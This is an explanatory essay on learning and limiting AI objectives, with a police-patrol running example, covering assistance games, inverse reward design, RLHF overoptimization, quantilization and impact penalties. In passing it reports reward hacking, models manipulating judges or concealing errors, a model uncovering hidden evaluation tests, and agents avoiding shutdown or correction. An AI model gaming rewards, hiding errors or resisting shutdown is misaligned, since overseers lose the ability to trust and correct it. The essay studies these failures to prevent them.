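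## Learning the goal from people instead of writing it down

No designer can write down everything people care about, so many researchers have looked for ways for a machine to learn the goal from people. It can watch what they do, ask which of two results they prefer, or study the objective they tried to write. These methods all assume that people's behaviour or judgements reveal what they want, and someone still has to decide whose to use.

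### Inferring a reward from behaviour

A reinforcement learning program starts with a reward and finds behaviour that earns it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with a record of someone's behaviour and finds a reward that would explain it. Many versions assume that people are *noisily rational*, which means that they usually choose the better option but sometimes slip at random. If option *a* is worth *V*(*a*; *w*) to someone whose reward is *w*, the probability that they choose it is

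$$P(a \mid w) = \frac{e^{\beta V(a;\, w)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta V(a';\, w)}}$$

where a larger *β* means fewer slips.

Suppose a police commander has one free patrol and must send it to either a domestic dispute or a shop theft. The dispute is worth 2 points more to her if she mainly wants to prevent injuries, and the shop is worth 2 points more if she mainly wants to prevent theft. With *β* = 1, she would choose the dispute 88 per cent of the time in the first case and 12 per cent in the second. A program that starts with even odds on the two goals and sees her choose the dispute three times in a row should then put the odds at about 400 to 1 that she mainly wants to prevent injuries.

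This works only if her mistakes are random. If she wrongly believes that most shop alarms are false, she will pass over the shop every time, and the program will conclude that she cares little about theft. Armstrong and Mindermann point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that human errors are often systematic in this way, which biases the inference.

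*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two other flaws in inverse reinforcement learning. The first is that a machine that adopted the reward it inferred from watching people in the morning would try to get coffee for itself. Having the machine maximize the person's reward instead fixes this. The second flaw is harder to fix. The method assumes that people act as efficiently as they would alone, but someone teaching a newcomer to make coffee will slow down, explain the steps and show where the spare coffee is.

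### Machines that are uncertain of the goal

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed what researchers now call an *assistance game*. A person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ₕ, *a*ᵣ; *θ*), which depends on the state of the world *s*, the person's action *a*ₕ, the machine's action *a*ᵣ, and a description of the goal *θ*. Only the person knows *θ*. The machine starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act.

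In one of their examples, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth *θ* to the person and a staple 1 − *θ*. Suppose *θ* is really 0.52, and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.

If the person acts as though she were alone, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her. The robot then infers that *θ* is above 0.5, estimates it at the average, 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, the robot concludes that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. She gives up 0.04 in the first round and gains 3.2 in the second. She has a reason to teach the robot because they share a reward, even though the rules don't require it.

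Uncertainty about the goal can also give a machine a reason to let people stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can bypass human oversight and act, or leave the decision to a person. Suppose System C, the imagined agent with wide powers over a city, has a plan with an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the city and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting immediately has an expected value of 4. Leaving the decision to a commander who can tell a good plan from a bad one raises the expected value to 8, because she will veto the plan if it is bad. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, the expected value is 8 − 12*e*, so System C should still defer to her if she is wrong less than a third of the time.

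If System C is certain that the plan is worth 10, deferring to someone who makes any mistakes can only lower the expected value. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that when the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave the off switch alone only if it is uncertain. The protection therefore disappears once a machine becomes certain, even if it is certain of the wrong goal.

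For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were few possible goals. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed and no longer required the person to be rational. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. An assistant that can't see the plan helps a player build a house in an environment based on the video game Minecraft. Each correct block earns a point and each incorrect one loses a point. Their program learns to predict the player's actions and the rewards, and uses these predictions to plan.

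They tested it on houses that it had not seen in training, with a simulated player who imitated human building. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, gave almost no help:

| Assistant | House completed | Player's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Human players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too tall and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

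This is good evidence that the method can handle a very large number of goals. But the player had a complete blueprint, and every block was either right or wrong. A police commander has no blueprint for a safe city, and may not know which future she prefers until she sees it.

The assistant also needs an accurate model of how people act. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what a machine learns from an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else. If System C assumes that the commander vetoes only harmful plans, it will wrongly infer that a good plan is harmful when she vetoes it to please the mayor.

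### Treating the stated objective as evidence

Designers usually do write an objective, and even a wrong one contains useful information. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a machine should treat the written objective as evidence of what the designer wanted, and interpret it given the environment she had in mind.

Let *φ* be a list of a plan's features, such as the number of burglaries it prevents and the number of complaints it causes. A reward gives each feature a weight, so the value of a plan is *w*ᵀ*φ*, the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. The designer has true weights *w* but writes down proxy weights *w̃* for an environment *M̃*. Let *φ̃* be the features she expects from a program that follows her proxy there. The method assumes that she is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to good results in that environment:

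$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w, \tilde{M}) = \frac{e^{\beta w^\top \tilde{\phi}}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\tilde{w}'} e^{\beta w^\top \tilde{\phi}'}$$

The sum covers every proxy she could have written, and *β* measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{e^{\beta w^\top \tilde{\phi}}}{Z(w)} \, P(w)$$

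Suppose a designer is writing a metric for patrols in a city with two possible plans. The light plan prevents 9 burglaries a month and causes 2 complaints, while the heavy plan prevents 12 and causes 10. She considers two metrics, "burglaries prevented" and "burglaries prevented minus complaints", and chooses the second. A program that maximizes it picks the light plan.

Another city then adopts her metric. It has a drug treatment clinic, which the first city did not, and she never considered whether officers should stand outside one. They might protect the patients or frighten them away. The program therefore considers two possible weights for each patrol outside the clinic, +5 and −5, and two possible views of complaints. It starts by giving each of the four combinations a probability of 25 per cent. With *β* = 1, the calculation is as follows:

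| Possible true reward | Light plan | Heavy plan | Likelihood of her metric | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglaries only, clinic patrols good | 9 | 12 | 0.047 | 2.3% |
| Burglaries only, clinic patrols bad | 9 | 12 | 0.047 | 2.3% |
| Burglaries minus complaints, clinic patrols good | 7 | 2 | 0.993 | 47.7% |
| Burglaries minus complaints, clinic patrols bad | 7 | 2 | 0.993 | 47.7% |

For example, the likelihood in the third row is *e*⁷ / (*e*⁷ + *e*²) = 0.993. Her metric is strong evidence that complaints matter, because someone who cared only about burglaries would have preferred the heavy plan. But it provides no evidence about the clinic, because every plan in the first city had zero clinic patrols. A program that took the metric literally would treat the missing clinic weight as zero.

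In the second city, the program has to choose between two routes:

| | Past the clinic | Around the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Burglaries prevented | 12 | 10 |
| Complaints | 2 | 2 |
| Patrols outside the clinic | 3 | 0 |
| Value on the stated metric | 10 | 8 |
| Expected value over the four rewards | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| Value under the worst of the four | −5 | 8 |

A program that took the metric literally would send officers past the clinic. One that maximized expected value would too, because the good and bad possibilities cancel out. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues therefore have the program choose the plan with the best worst case, which is the route around the clinic.

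That rule depends on what counts as zero. Suppose the city's software records three minus the number of patrols outside the clinic, instead of the number itself. This feature is then zero for the route past the clinic and three for the route around it. The worst cases become 10 for the first route and −7 for the second, so the program sends officers past the clinic, although nothing in the city has changed. The remedy is to measure features relative to a reference. Of the references that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried, the average features in the original environment worked best. Here that would make "no patrols outside the clinic" the reference again.

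The method was tested in a grid world where a robot has to reach a target. The designer's map contained only dirt, grass and the target, but 5 per cent of the test map was lava. Robots that used the method avoided the lava much more often than robots that took the reward literally, even when no sensor was designed to detect lava. The task was harder when software first classified each square as dirt, grass or target, because it could mistake lava for the target.

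The method also makes a program avoid good things that the designer did not foresee. If patrols outside the clinic would protect patients, the program in the example will leave them unprotected. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest using the uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer. That would be sensible here, since a phone call to the clinic might settle the matter.

As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes, the method takes as known both the set of proxies the designer could have chosen and how the program will respond to each. Real designers do not choose from a known list. If the designer had never thought of subtracting complaints, her choice of a metric based on burglaries alone would be little evidence of whether complaints mattered to her. The true reward must also be among the possibilities the program considers, and a program with no way to represent the clinic could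 not be uncertain about it.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) offers a practical improvement, in which designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and the program treats them all as evidence about one underlying reward. If police in the second city wrote a metric that made patrols avoid the clinic, the program could combine it with the first city's metric and infer that clinic patrols were probably bad. This should work well for differences that local people know about, but not for changes that nobody expects.

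### Reward models trained on comparisons

Many goals are too vague for anyone to list their features, though people can still recognise a better result when they see two side by side. Developers of language models use such comparisons in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person chooses the better one.
2. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to score answers so that the scores predict people's choices.
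3. Further training changes the first model so that its answers get higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving far from where it started.

The usual formula for the second step, named after Bradley and Terry, says that a person will prefer answer *a* to answer *b* with probability

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

where *r* is the score. An answer that scores one point more than another should win 73 per cent of the time.

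In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured what happens when training optimises too hard for a reward model's scores. Human labels were expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. The large model labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on most of these, then optimised against the smaller models.

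Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original, which is a measure of how far training has moved it. The true score followed one curve when they picked the best of *n* answers and another when they used reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best of } n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Both curves rise and then fall. If *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2 in the first formula, for example, the true score peaks when the program picks the best of about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers, the true score is 7 per cent below its peak, although the smaller model gives the chosen answer a higher score than it did at the peak. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose this formula using tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

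Normally distributed noise in the reward model cannot explain the fall in the true score, because it would only make that score rise more slowly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation reaches answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Collecting fresh comparisons during training should also help. If the constants stay the same, doing so *k* times adds *βd* log *k* to the final score under reinforcement learning.

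Some newer methods train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too, and that the reinforcement learning formula fits them well. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more data would help. They used a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new requests and recorded the highest true score. It grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is extremely slowly. In their theoretical model, the most that anyone can gain over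 the original model is

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons, *K* is the limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *p* is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given request, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the true reward. If *p* is 1 and *K* is not the limiting factor, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling from about 3.8 standard deviations to 5.2. A developer would be buying 500 times as much data for a gain of 37 per cent.

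The exact shape of the curve is less certain than the finding that growth is slow. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, and slightly better when the labels contained random errors. The theory also assumes that the values of different answers are independent, much as Marklund and colleagues assumed for outcomes. But growth proportional to the amount of data fitted badly in every test.

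Both sets of experiments measure how well one model learns another model's preferences, so they leave out any difference between what people choose and what they want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. The same people watching from the same angle would have kept rewarding this trick, however many comparisons they made. Residents comparing two patrol plans would have the same difficulty, because they can't see which plan will prevent more burglaries.

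### Written principles, rubrics and automatic checks

Developers can save money by having a language model make the comparisons. They write principles, such as "choose the answer that better respects privacy", and the model judges which of two answers follows them better. Anthropic introduced a version of this in 2022 under the name constitutional AI. A *rubric* is more specific. It lists criteria for a particular task, and a model grades each one. If *gₖ* is the grade on criterion *k* and *wₖ* its weight, the reward is

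$$r = \sum_k w_k g_k$$

A city could ask a judge model to grade System C's plans on whether they target burglary, share the burden of searches fairly, protect privacy and give residents a way to complain. This has advantages over a crime count. Residents can read the criteria and argue about them, and a model trained on a vast amount of human writing can recognise many privacy violations that nobody listed.

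The rubric is weak because it leaves out so much. With ten yes-or-no criteria of equal weight, a plan can get only 11 scores, and every plan with full marks looks equally good. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call a group of behaviours that receive the same score an equivalence class. In their example, a flawed evaluator gives a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. If adding a paragraph about respect for residents satisfies a criterion as well as changing the searches does, training will favour whichever is easier.

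A judge model adds its own errors. Wang and colleagues point out that training then aims at one model's approximation of human values, so the trained system inherits that model's blind spots and biases. They add that in settings such as rubric grading, systems may learn to manipulate the judge, comply selectively or conceal errors. Changing the judge would expose some of this behavior, but judges trained on similar data may share blind spots.

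Another option is a *verifiable reward*, which a program can check, for example by running tests on code or comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one. This removes the judge's opinion, but Wang and colleagues note that a checker looking only at the final answer will reward a lucky guess as much as sound reasoning. Checks on code can also fail, as when GPT-5.6 Sol uncovered the hidden tests in METR's evaluation.

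For crime prevention, the results a computer can check are mostly counts of recorded crime, which would fall if the phone line for reporting crimes were slow. A judge using a rubric can consider fairness and privacy, but has to grade the plan's description before anyone knows what the plan will do. Using both would make some tricks harder, since the judge might notice that a plan slows the phone line, but neither would measure how many crimes the plan prevents.

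In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, the true score rose before it fell as the system optimised a proxy. Marklund and colleagues proved that even a very crude proxy can help if a system does not pursue it too hard. Wang and colleagues therefore go too far when they call reward hacking an inevitable consequence of reducing complex values to a simple score and optimising it.

### Why behaviour cannot separate aims from mistakes

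The methods so far need some assumption about how people's aims lead to their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether a machine could learn that assumption from behaviour as well. They describe a person by a reward *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns the reward into a policy *π*, meaning what the person does in each situation:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and false beliefs. A machine that knows *π* perfectly still has to work out both *p* and *R*, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward at all fits any behaviour if one chooses a suitable planner. Suppose a commander always sends her patrols to the same three streets. All of the following explanations fit:

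| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| She chooses well, with some biases | She wants to prevent crime |
| She always does what she wants at that moment | She wants patrols on those three streets |
| She acts from habit, whatever she wants | She wants nothing |
| She always chooses the worst option for her aims | She wants no patrols on those three streets |

Watching a person in more situations does not show which explanation of her behavior is right, because each one can be extended to fit whatever she does next. A machine that picked the wrong explanation could do great harm. Whatever policy it follows, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half the greatest possible loss.

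Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation in cases like this. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By this measure, the last three explanations are among the simplest, because a short program can construct each from her behaviour alone. The first has to specify her biases in detail. For example, people will pay more for goods after thinking of a high but irrelevant number, and a full account would have to give the size of this effect for chocolate and for wine.

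Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour also doesn't distinguish a reward from its opposite. If a planner *p* and a reward *R* explain the behaviour, so do the reversed planner and the reward −*R*, and the reversed pair needs only a few more lines of code.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't fully prove this argument. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, so they have to assume a "reasonable" one. They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is complicated, and support this with evidence about human biases.

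Defenders of learning from behaviour can reply that people routinely work out what others want, even when those others make mistakes. For example, we often agree that a friend who missed a train did not want to miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They expect that a machine given a few such assumptions could learn the rest from data. One approach they mention starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a person's systematic errors.

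Another reply is that many apparent errors are sensible uses of limited time and attention. A commander who keeps to three streets may be saving herself an hour of analysis each night. Armstrong and Mindermann think this idea could help in theory but would be extremely difficult to apply in practice. They also think it assumes that people have roughly the goals that evolution "intended".

A machine could also ask her. Her answer is also behaviour, so the machine must still assume that she is honest and knows what she wants. Those assumptions are usually reasonable, and language models have probably absorbed many others like them from human writing. The result shows that observation alone cannot supply such assumptions, but it does not prevent machines from learning what people want. Designers should therefore state the assumptions they use and check them.

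In Eckhouse's model of Compstat, a police officer would rather investigate than make minor arrests, but strict supervision makes the arrests a safer choice. A program that inferred her preferences from her work alone would conclude that she preferred minor arrests, and might help her make more of them. A program that also had data on the penalties could correct for them, but only if someone specified that she disliked being penalised and was responding sensibly.

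### Whose judgements count

In an assistance game, the machine's task is usually to serve one person, but public safety involves everyone in a city. A machine that learned its goal from the police commander would serve her aims, which might include her own promotion. In their paper on assistance games, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a group of people with competing objectives only as an interesting extension.

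The usual method of learning from many residents' comparisons can produce a bad result even if everyone answers honestly. Suppose 100 residents compare a plan that relies on many searches with one that uses few. Seventy would feel slightly safer with the searches, a gain of 1 each. The other thirty, whom officers would keep stopping, would lose 5 each. With the searches, the residents would lose 80 overall. But 70 per cent of the comparisons favour the searches, so a reward model that follows the Bradley–Terry formula will score that plan ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 points higher, and a program that maximizes the score will always choose it.

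The reward model reflects how many people prefer each plan, but not how much the choice matters to them. The city could ask people how strong their preferences are, but they might exaggerate.

The system's designers also bring their own assumptions. Anyone who decides that a resident's opposition to patrols is a bias rather than a preference has taken a side in the dispute. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. Other studies found that people disagreed about which choice in an experiment was rational, and that the order of questions could change what people said about their own values.

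For forecasting systems, there is a way to keep much of this dispute out of the software. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, compares two designs. One builds the user's preferences into training, and the other trains a model to give accurate probabilities and applies the preferences afterwards. If a false alarm costs *c*ꜰᴘ and a missed event costs *c*ꜰɴ, the user should act whenever the probability is at least

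$$\tau = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}$$

Suppose System A, the imagined forecasting tool, gives the probability of a burglary on each street tonight. If a missed burglary is four times as bad as a wasted patrol, the commander should send a patrol wherever the probability is at least 20 per cent. If the council later decides that a missed burglary is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 per cent and nobody has to retrain the model. Had the designers built the original ratio into training, the model might have failed to distinguish a 5 per cent street from a 15 per cent street, since neither needed a patrol under the old threshold. Under the new one, the 15 per cent street does.

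Gans proves that, for any such decision, keeping preferences out of training is at least as good as building them in, provided that building them in would make further information less valuable to the training process. That condition does not hold for every common way of weighting errors. The user must also apply the threshold correctly, and a tired commander may do better with a simple recommendation. The model will still predict recorded burglaries rather than all burglaries, but the council can decide in public how much each kind of error matters and change that decision after an election.

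Gans applies the same reasoning to language models. Human feedback concentrates a model on one fixed weighting of people's preferences. This makes the model less useful when those preferences vary or change, and can amplify any error in the reward. Unlike System A, System C cannot postpone the choice, because it needs a way to rank plans before it can act.

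## Limiting how hard a proxy is pursued

However System C learns to rank plans, the ranking will contain errors, and a system that always takes the top plan will tend to choose one that is ranked too high by mistake. Several proposals are designed to work despite these errors by restricting how a system uses its proxy. Marklund and colleagues proved that even a crude proxy can help a suitably restricted system.

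### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed *quantilization* as an alternative to maximizing. It needs a trusted baseline, such as the plans that experienced police commanders would draw up, each with the probability that a commander would choose it. A *q*-quantilizer then works in three steps:

1. Rank the baseline's plans by their proxy scores.
2. Keep the best-scoring plans that together make up a fraction *q* of the baseline's probability.
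3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its baseline probability.

If *q* is 0.1, discarding nine tenths of the probability makes each remaining plan ten times as likely. In general, if the baseline picks plan *a* with probability *D*(*a*), the quantilizer's probability *Q*(*a*) has a limit:

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Suppose commanders have a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing a plan that strips one district of all its officers. With *q* = 0.1, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 100 chance of picking that plan, whatever its score, while a maximizer would pick it every time if it had the highest score.

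The same limit applies to any kind of expected harm, including kinds that nobody has thought of. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) puts the expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer at no more than 10 times the baseline's, and from a 0.01-quantilizer at no more than 100 times. No other rule that stays within this limit for every possible harm has a higher expected score.

The price is lower performance when the proxy is good. In the earlier example of patrol plans, each plan's score was its goal value plus an error. If the baseline picks from those plans at random, the expected goal values are approximately as follows:

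| How the department chooses | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Any plan at random | 0 | 0 |
| A random plan from the best tenth | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| A random plan from the best hundredth | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| The best of 1,000 plans | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| The best of 1,000,000 plans | 3.4 | 0.003 |

A 0.1-quantilizer achieves about half as much as the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans when errors are normal, but roughly nine times as much when they are heavy-tailed. The department would need to know which kind of error it faces to choose *q* well.

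### What quantilization assumes

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* favours designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers, over relying solely on training before deployment. How safe a quantilizer is depends on its baseline. In the paper's railway example, a faulty proxy gives a collision the highest score. A 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the top tenth of the baseline's actions, as ranked by the proxy. If the baseline is human signallers who cause a collision once in a million times, the quantilizer will cause one at most once in 100,000 times. If the baseline instead picks among the four combinations of switch settings at random, the top tenth contains only the collision, and the quantilizer causes it every time.

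The limit also gives no protection against harms the baseline causes often. If commanders already send too many officers to one neighbourhood half the time, a limit of ten times that rate would allow it every time.

MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated decisions. Suppose a gang will take over a district if no officer visits for seven nights in a row, and each night commanders independently have a one in ten chance of leaving the district out of their plan. The chance of a takeover in a given week is then one in 10 million. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses a plan for the whole week raises that chance to at most one in a million. But if plans without the district score best, a 0.1-quantilizer that chooses a new plan each night could leave it out every time, making the takeover certain.

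Quantilizers also work poorly when ordinary actions in the baseline are very good or very bad. Commanders may order risky raids because they expect to save more lives than they lose. A quantilizer could make the raids that lose lives ten times as common without a matching increase in the benefits.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, identified a further condition by splitting a plan's true value into its proxy score *U* and an unmeasured part *I*. Suppose *I* averages at least −*k* under the baseline and never exceeds *c* for any plan. The quantilizer's expected true value is then at least

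$$E_Q[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,c$$

With *q* = 0.1, *k* = 0.1 and *c* = 0, the guaranteed value is 1 point below the average score of the top tenth. If the proxy can also undervalue a plan by up to 0.5, the guaranteed value drops by another 4.5 points. If there is no limit on how far the proxy can undervalue a plan, the quantilizer might discard the low-scoring plans that do enormous good that the proxy misses, so copying the baseline is the only strategy with any guarantee.

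Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks. In one, a car between two hills scored points for being far to the right, so an ordinary reinforcement learning program parked it on the right-hand hill and never reached the finish. In another, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, and the program made it fall over. In the third, a pinball-playing program trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely.

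The quantilizers beat the ordinary program in all three tasks, but only a 0.01-quantilizer in the hopping task did substantially better than imitating the human demonstrations. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball. One likely reason for the poor result is that the programs learned from a few hundred recorded games, so they only approximated a true quantilizer.

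### Penalties for leaving the baseline

Developers of language models usually charge a system for moving away from its baseline, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With the same formula as in Goldilocks' Law, where a larger *λ* means a weaker restraint, the best policy picks each plan with probability

$$P(a) \propto D(a)\, e^{\lambda r(a)}$$

where *r*(*a*) is the plan's score. Suppose the plan that strips a district of officers scores 10 points more than every other plan, and *λ* = 1. Its odds rise by a factor of *e*¹⁰, about 22,000, so the system goes from picking it once in 1,000 times to picking it 96 per cent of the time. If scores could differ by at most 2.3 points, no plan could become more than ten times as likely, which matches a 0.1-quantilizer. The penalty therefore gives a similar guarantee only if the range of scores is limited.

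The baseline in language-model training is also usually a model that imitates people, not the people themselves. If commanders would never slow down the emergency phone line, and the baseline were the commanders themselves, the penalty for slowing it would be infinite. But a model that imitates them would still give that choice some probability. If that probability is one in a million, a system that slows the line every time receives a penalty of only ln 1,000,000, or about 14, which a large enough reward outweighs.

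*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) develops this argument formally and tests it with Mixtral, an openly available language model. Mixtral tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and a reinforcement learning program penalised for departing from Mixtral's behaviour exploited this.

### Stopping early

Developers can also limit a system's search by ending training before it has fully optimised the proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted a curve to the results of picking the best of *n* answers, and on this curve the true score peaks at a certain distance from the original model. Stopping at half that distance keeps 75 per cent of the possible gain in true score. Going twice that distance loses all of the gain, and going further makes the system worse than it was at the start.

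This gives a reason to stop sooner when in doubt, but it does not show where the peak is. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the peak the *hacking threshold*. It describes four possible patterns as optimisation increases: the true reward may keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Because each pattern has at most one turning point, someone who can measure the true reward can find the best setting fairly easily.

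A city usually cannot tell in time when burglary has stopped falling. A yearly victim survey could show this, but by then a program that retrains every day would have made hundreds of further updates. Early stopping therefore works only as well as the independent measure developers use to decide when to stop.

### Proxies that correlate with the goal

Guaranteeing actual improvement requires some assumption about how good the proxy is. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward (*r* > 0) in the situations a baseline policy encounters. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that makes the true reward lower than the baseline's. A system that mostly hid crimes but prevented slightly more than the baseline would therefore not count as hacking.

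Their main theorem puts a lower limit on the true improvement:

$$\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma_R} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta \tilde{R}}{\sigma_{\tilde{R}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here Δ*R* and Δ*R̃* are the gains in true and proxy reward over the baseline, and each *σ* is the standard deviation of the corresponding reward under the baseline. The chi-squared divergence, *χ*², measures how far the new policy has moved from the baseline.

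A quantilizer that makes a single choice has a *χ*² of 1/*q* − 1, so the theorem can be applied to one directly. Suppose proxy scores follow a normal distribution and *r* is 0.8:

| Choose from | Proxy gain | *χ*² | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best half | 0.80 | 1 | 0.25 |
| The best tenth | 1.75 | 9 | −0.06 |

The gains are in standard deviations. Choosing from the best half is sure to help, but choosing from the best tenth might not, even with this fairly high correlation. The guarantee is cautious because it covers every way such a proxy could fail. If the true rewards were also normally distributed, choosing from the best tenth would gain about 1.4.

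The theorem also assumes that the system does only things the baseline sometimes does. Calculating *r* requires measuring the true reward for at least a sample of the baseline's decisions. A police department could estimate *r* by comparing its records with a victim survey, provided the survey is much closer to the truth than the records are.

The usual KL penalty compares the actions a system takes in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare *occupancy measures*, which record how often the system ends up in each situation and what it does there. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in actions, but it eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Similarly, answering each emergency call slightly later could lead residents to give up calling. The choice of *χ*² also matters, because it grows in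 proportion to how much more likely an action has become, while KL grows only with the logarithm.

They tested both kinds of penalty in five settings. In the traffic simulation, for example, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short journeys. A system that optimised speed without restraint blocked the slip roads so that cars already on the motorway could go faster. The figures below are median true rewards over five runs, and higher is better:

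| Setting | Baseline | No restraint | KL on actions | *χ*² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

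The two ways of comparing policies are equivalent for a chatbot, so the methods in the language-model row differ only in the type of divergence. Restraint prevented the collapse in almost every case, and the new penalty did best in each row. It recovered 84 per cent of the possible gain in traffic and 86 per cent in insulin dosing, but only 11 per cent in the pandemic, where the proxy left out the political damage caused by decisions. Staying close to the baseline in that case meant giving up most of the benefit.

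These results show each method at its best strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues identified using the true reward. A real designer would not have that reward. However, they found that penalties on occupancy worked over a wider range of strengths, so a bad guess at the strength would do less harm.

### Penalties for having a large effect

All these restraints need a trusted baseline policy. *Impact penalties* instead compare an action with doing nothing. In *attainable utility preservation*, a system pays for changing its own ability to achieve other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the reward for action *a* in situation *s* as

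$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where *Qᵢ* is how well the system could go on to achieve auxiliary goal *i*, and ∅ means doing nothing. Breaking a vase, for example, affects every goal that involves vases. The designers hope that a system which keeps many options open will also keep open the one they really wanted.

The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. A system that avoids shutdown gains ability compared with one that accepts it, so penalizing only losses would not discourage a system from avoiding correction.

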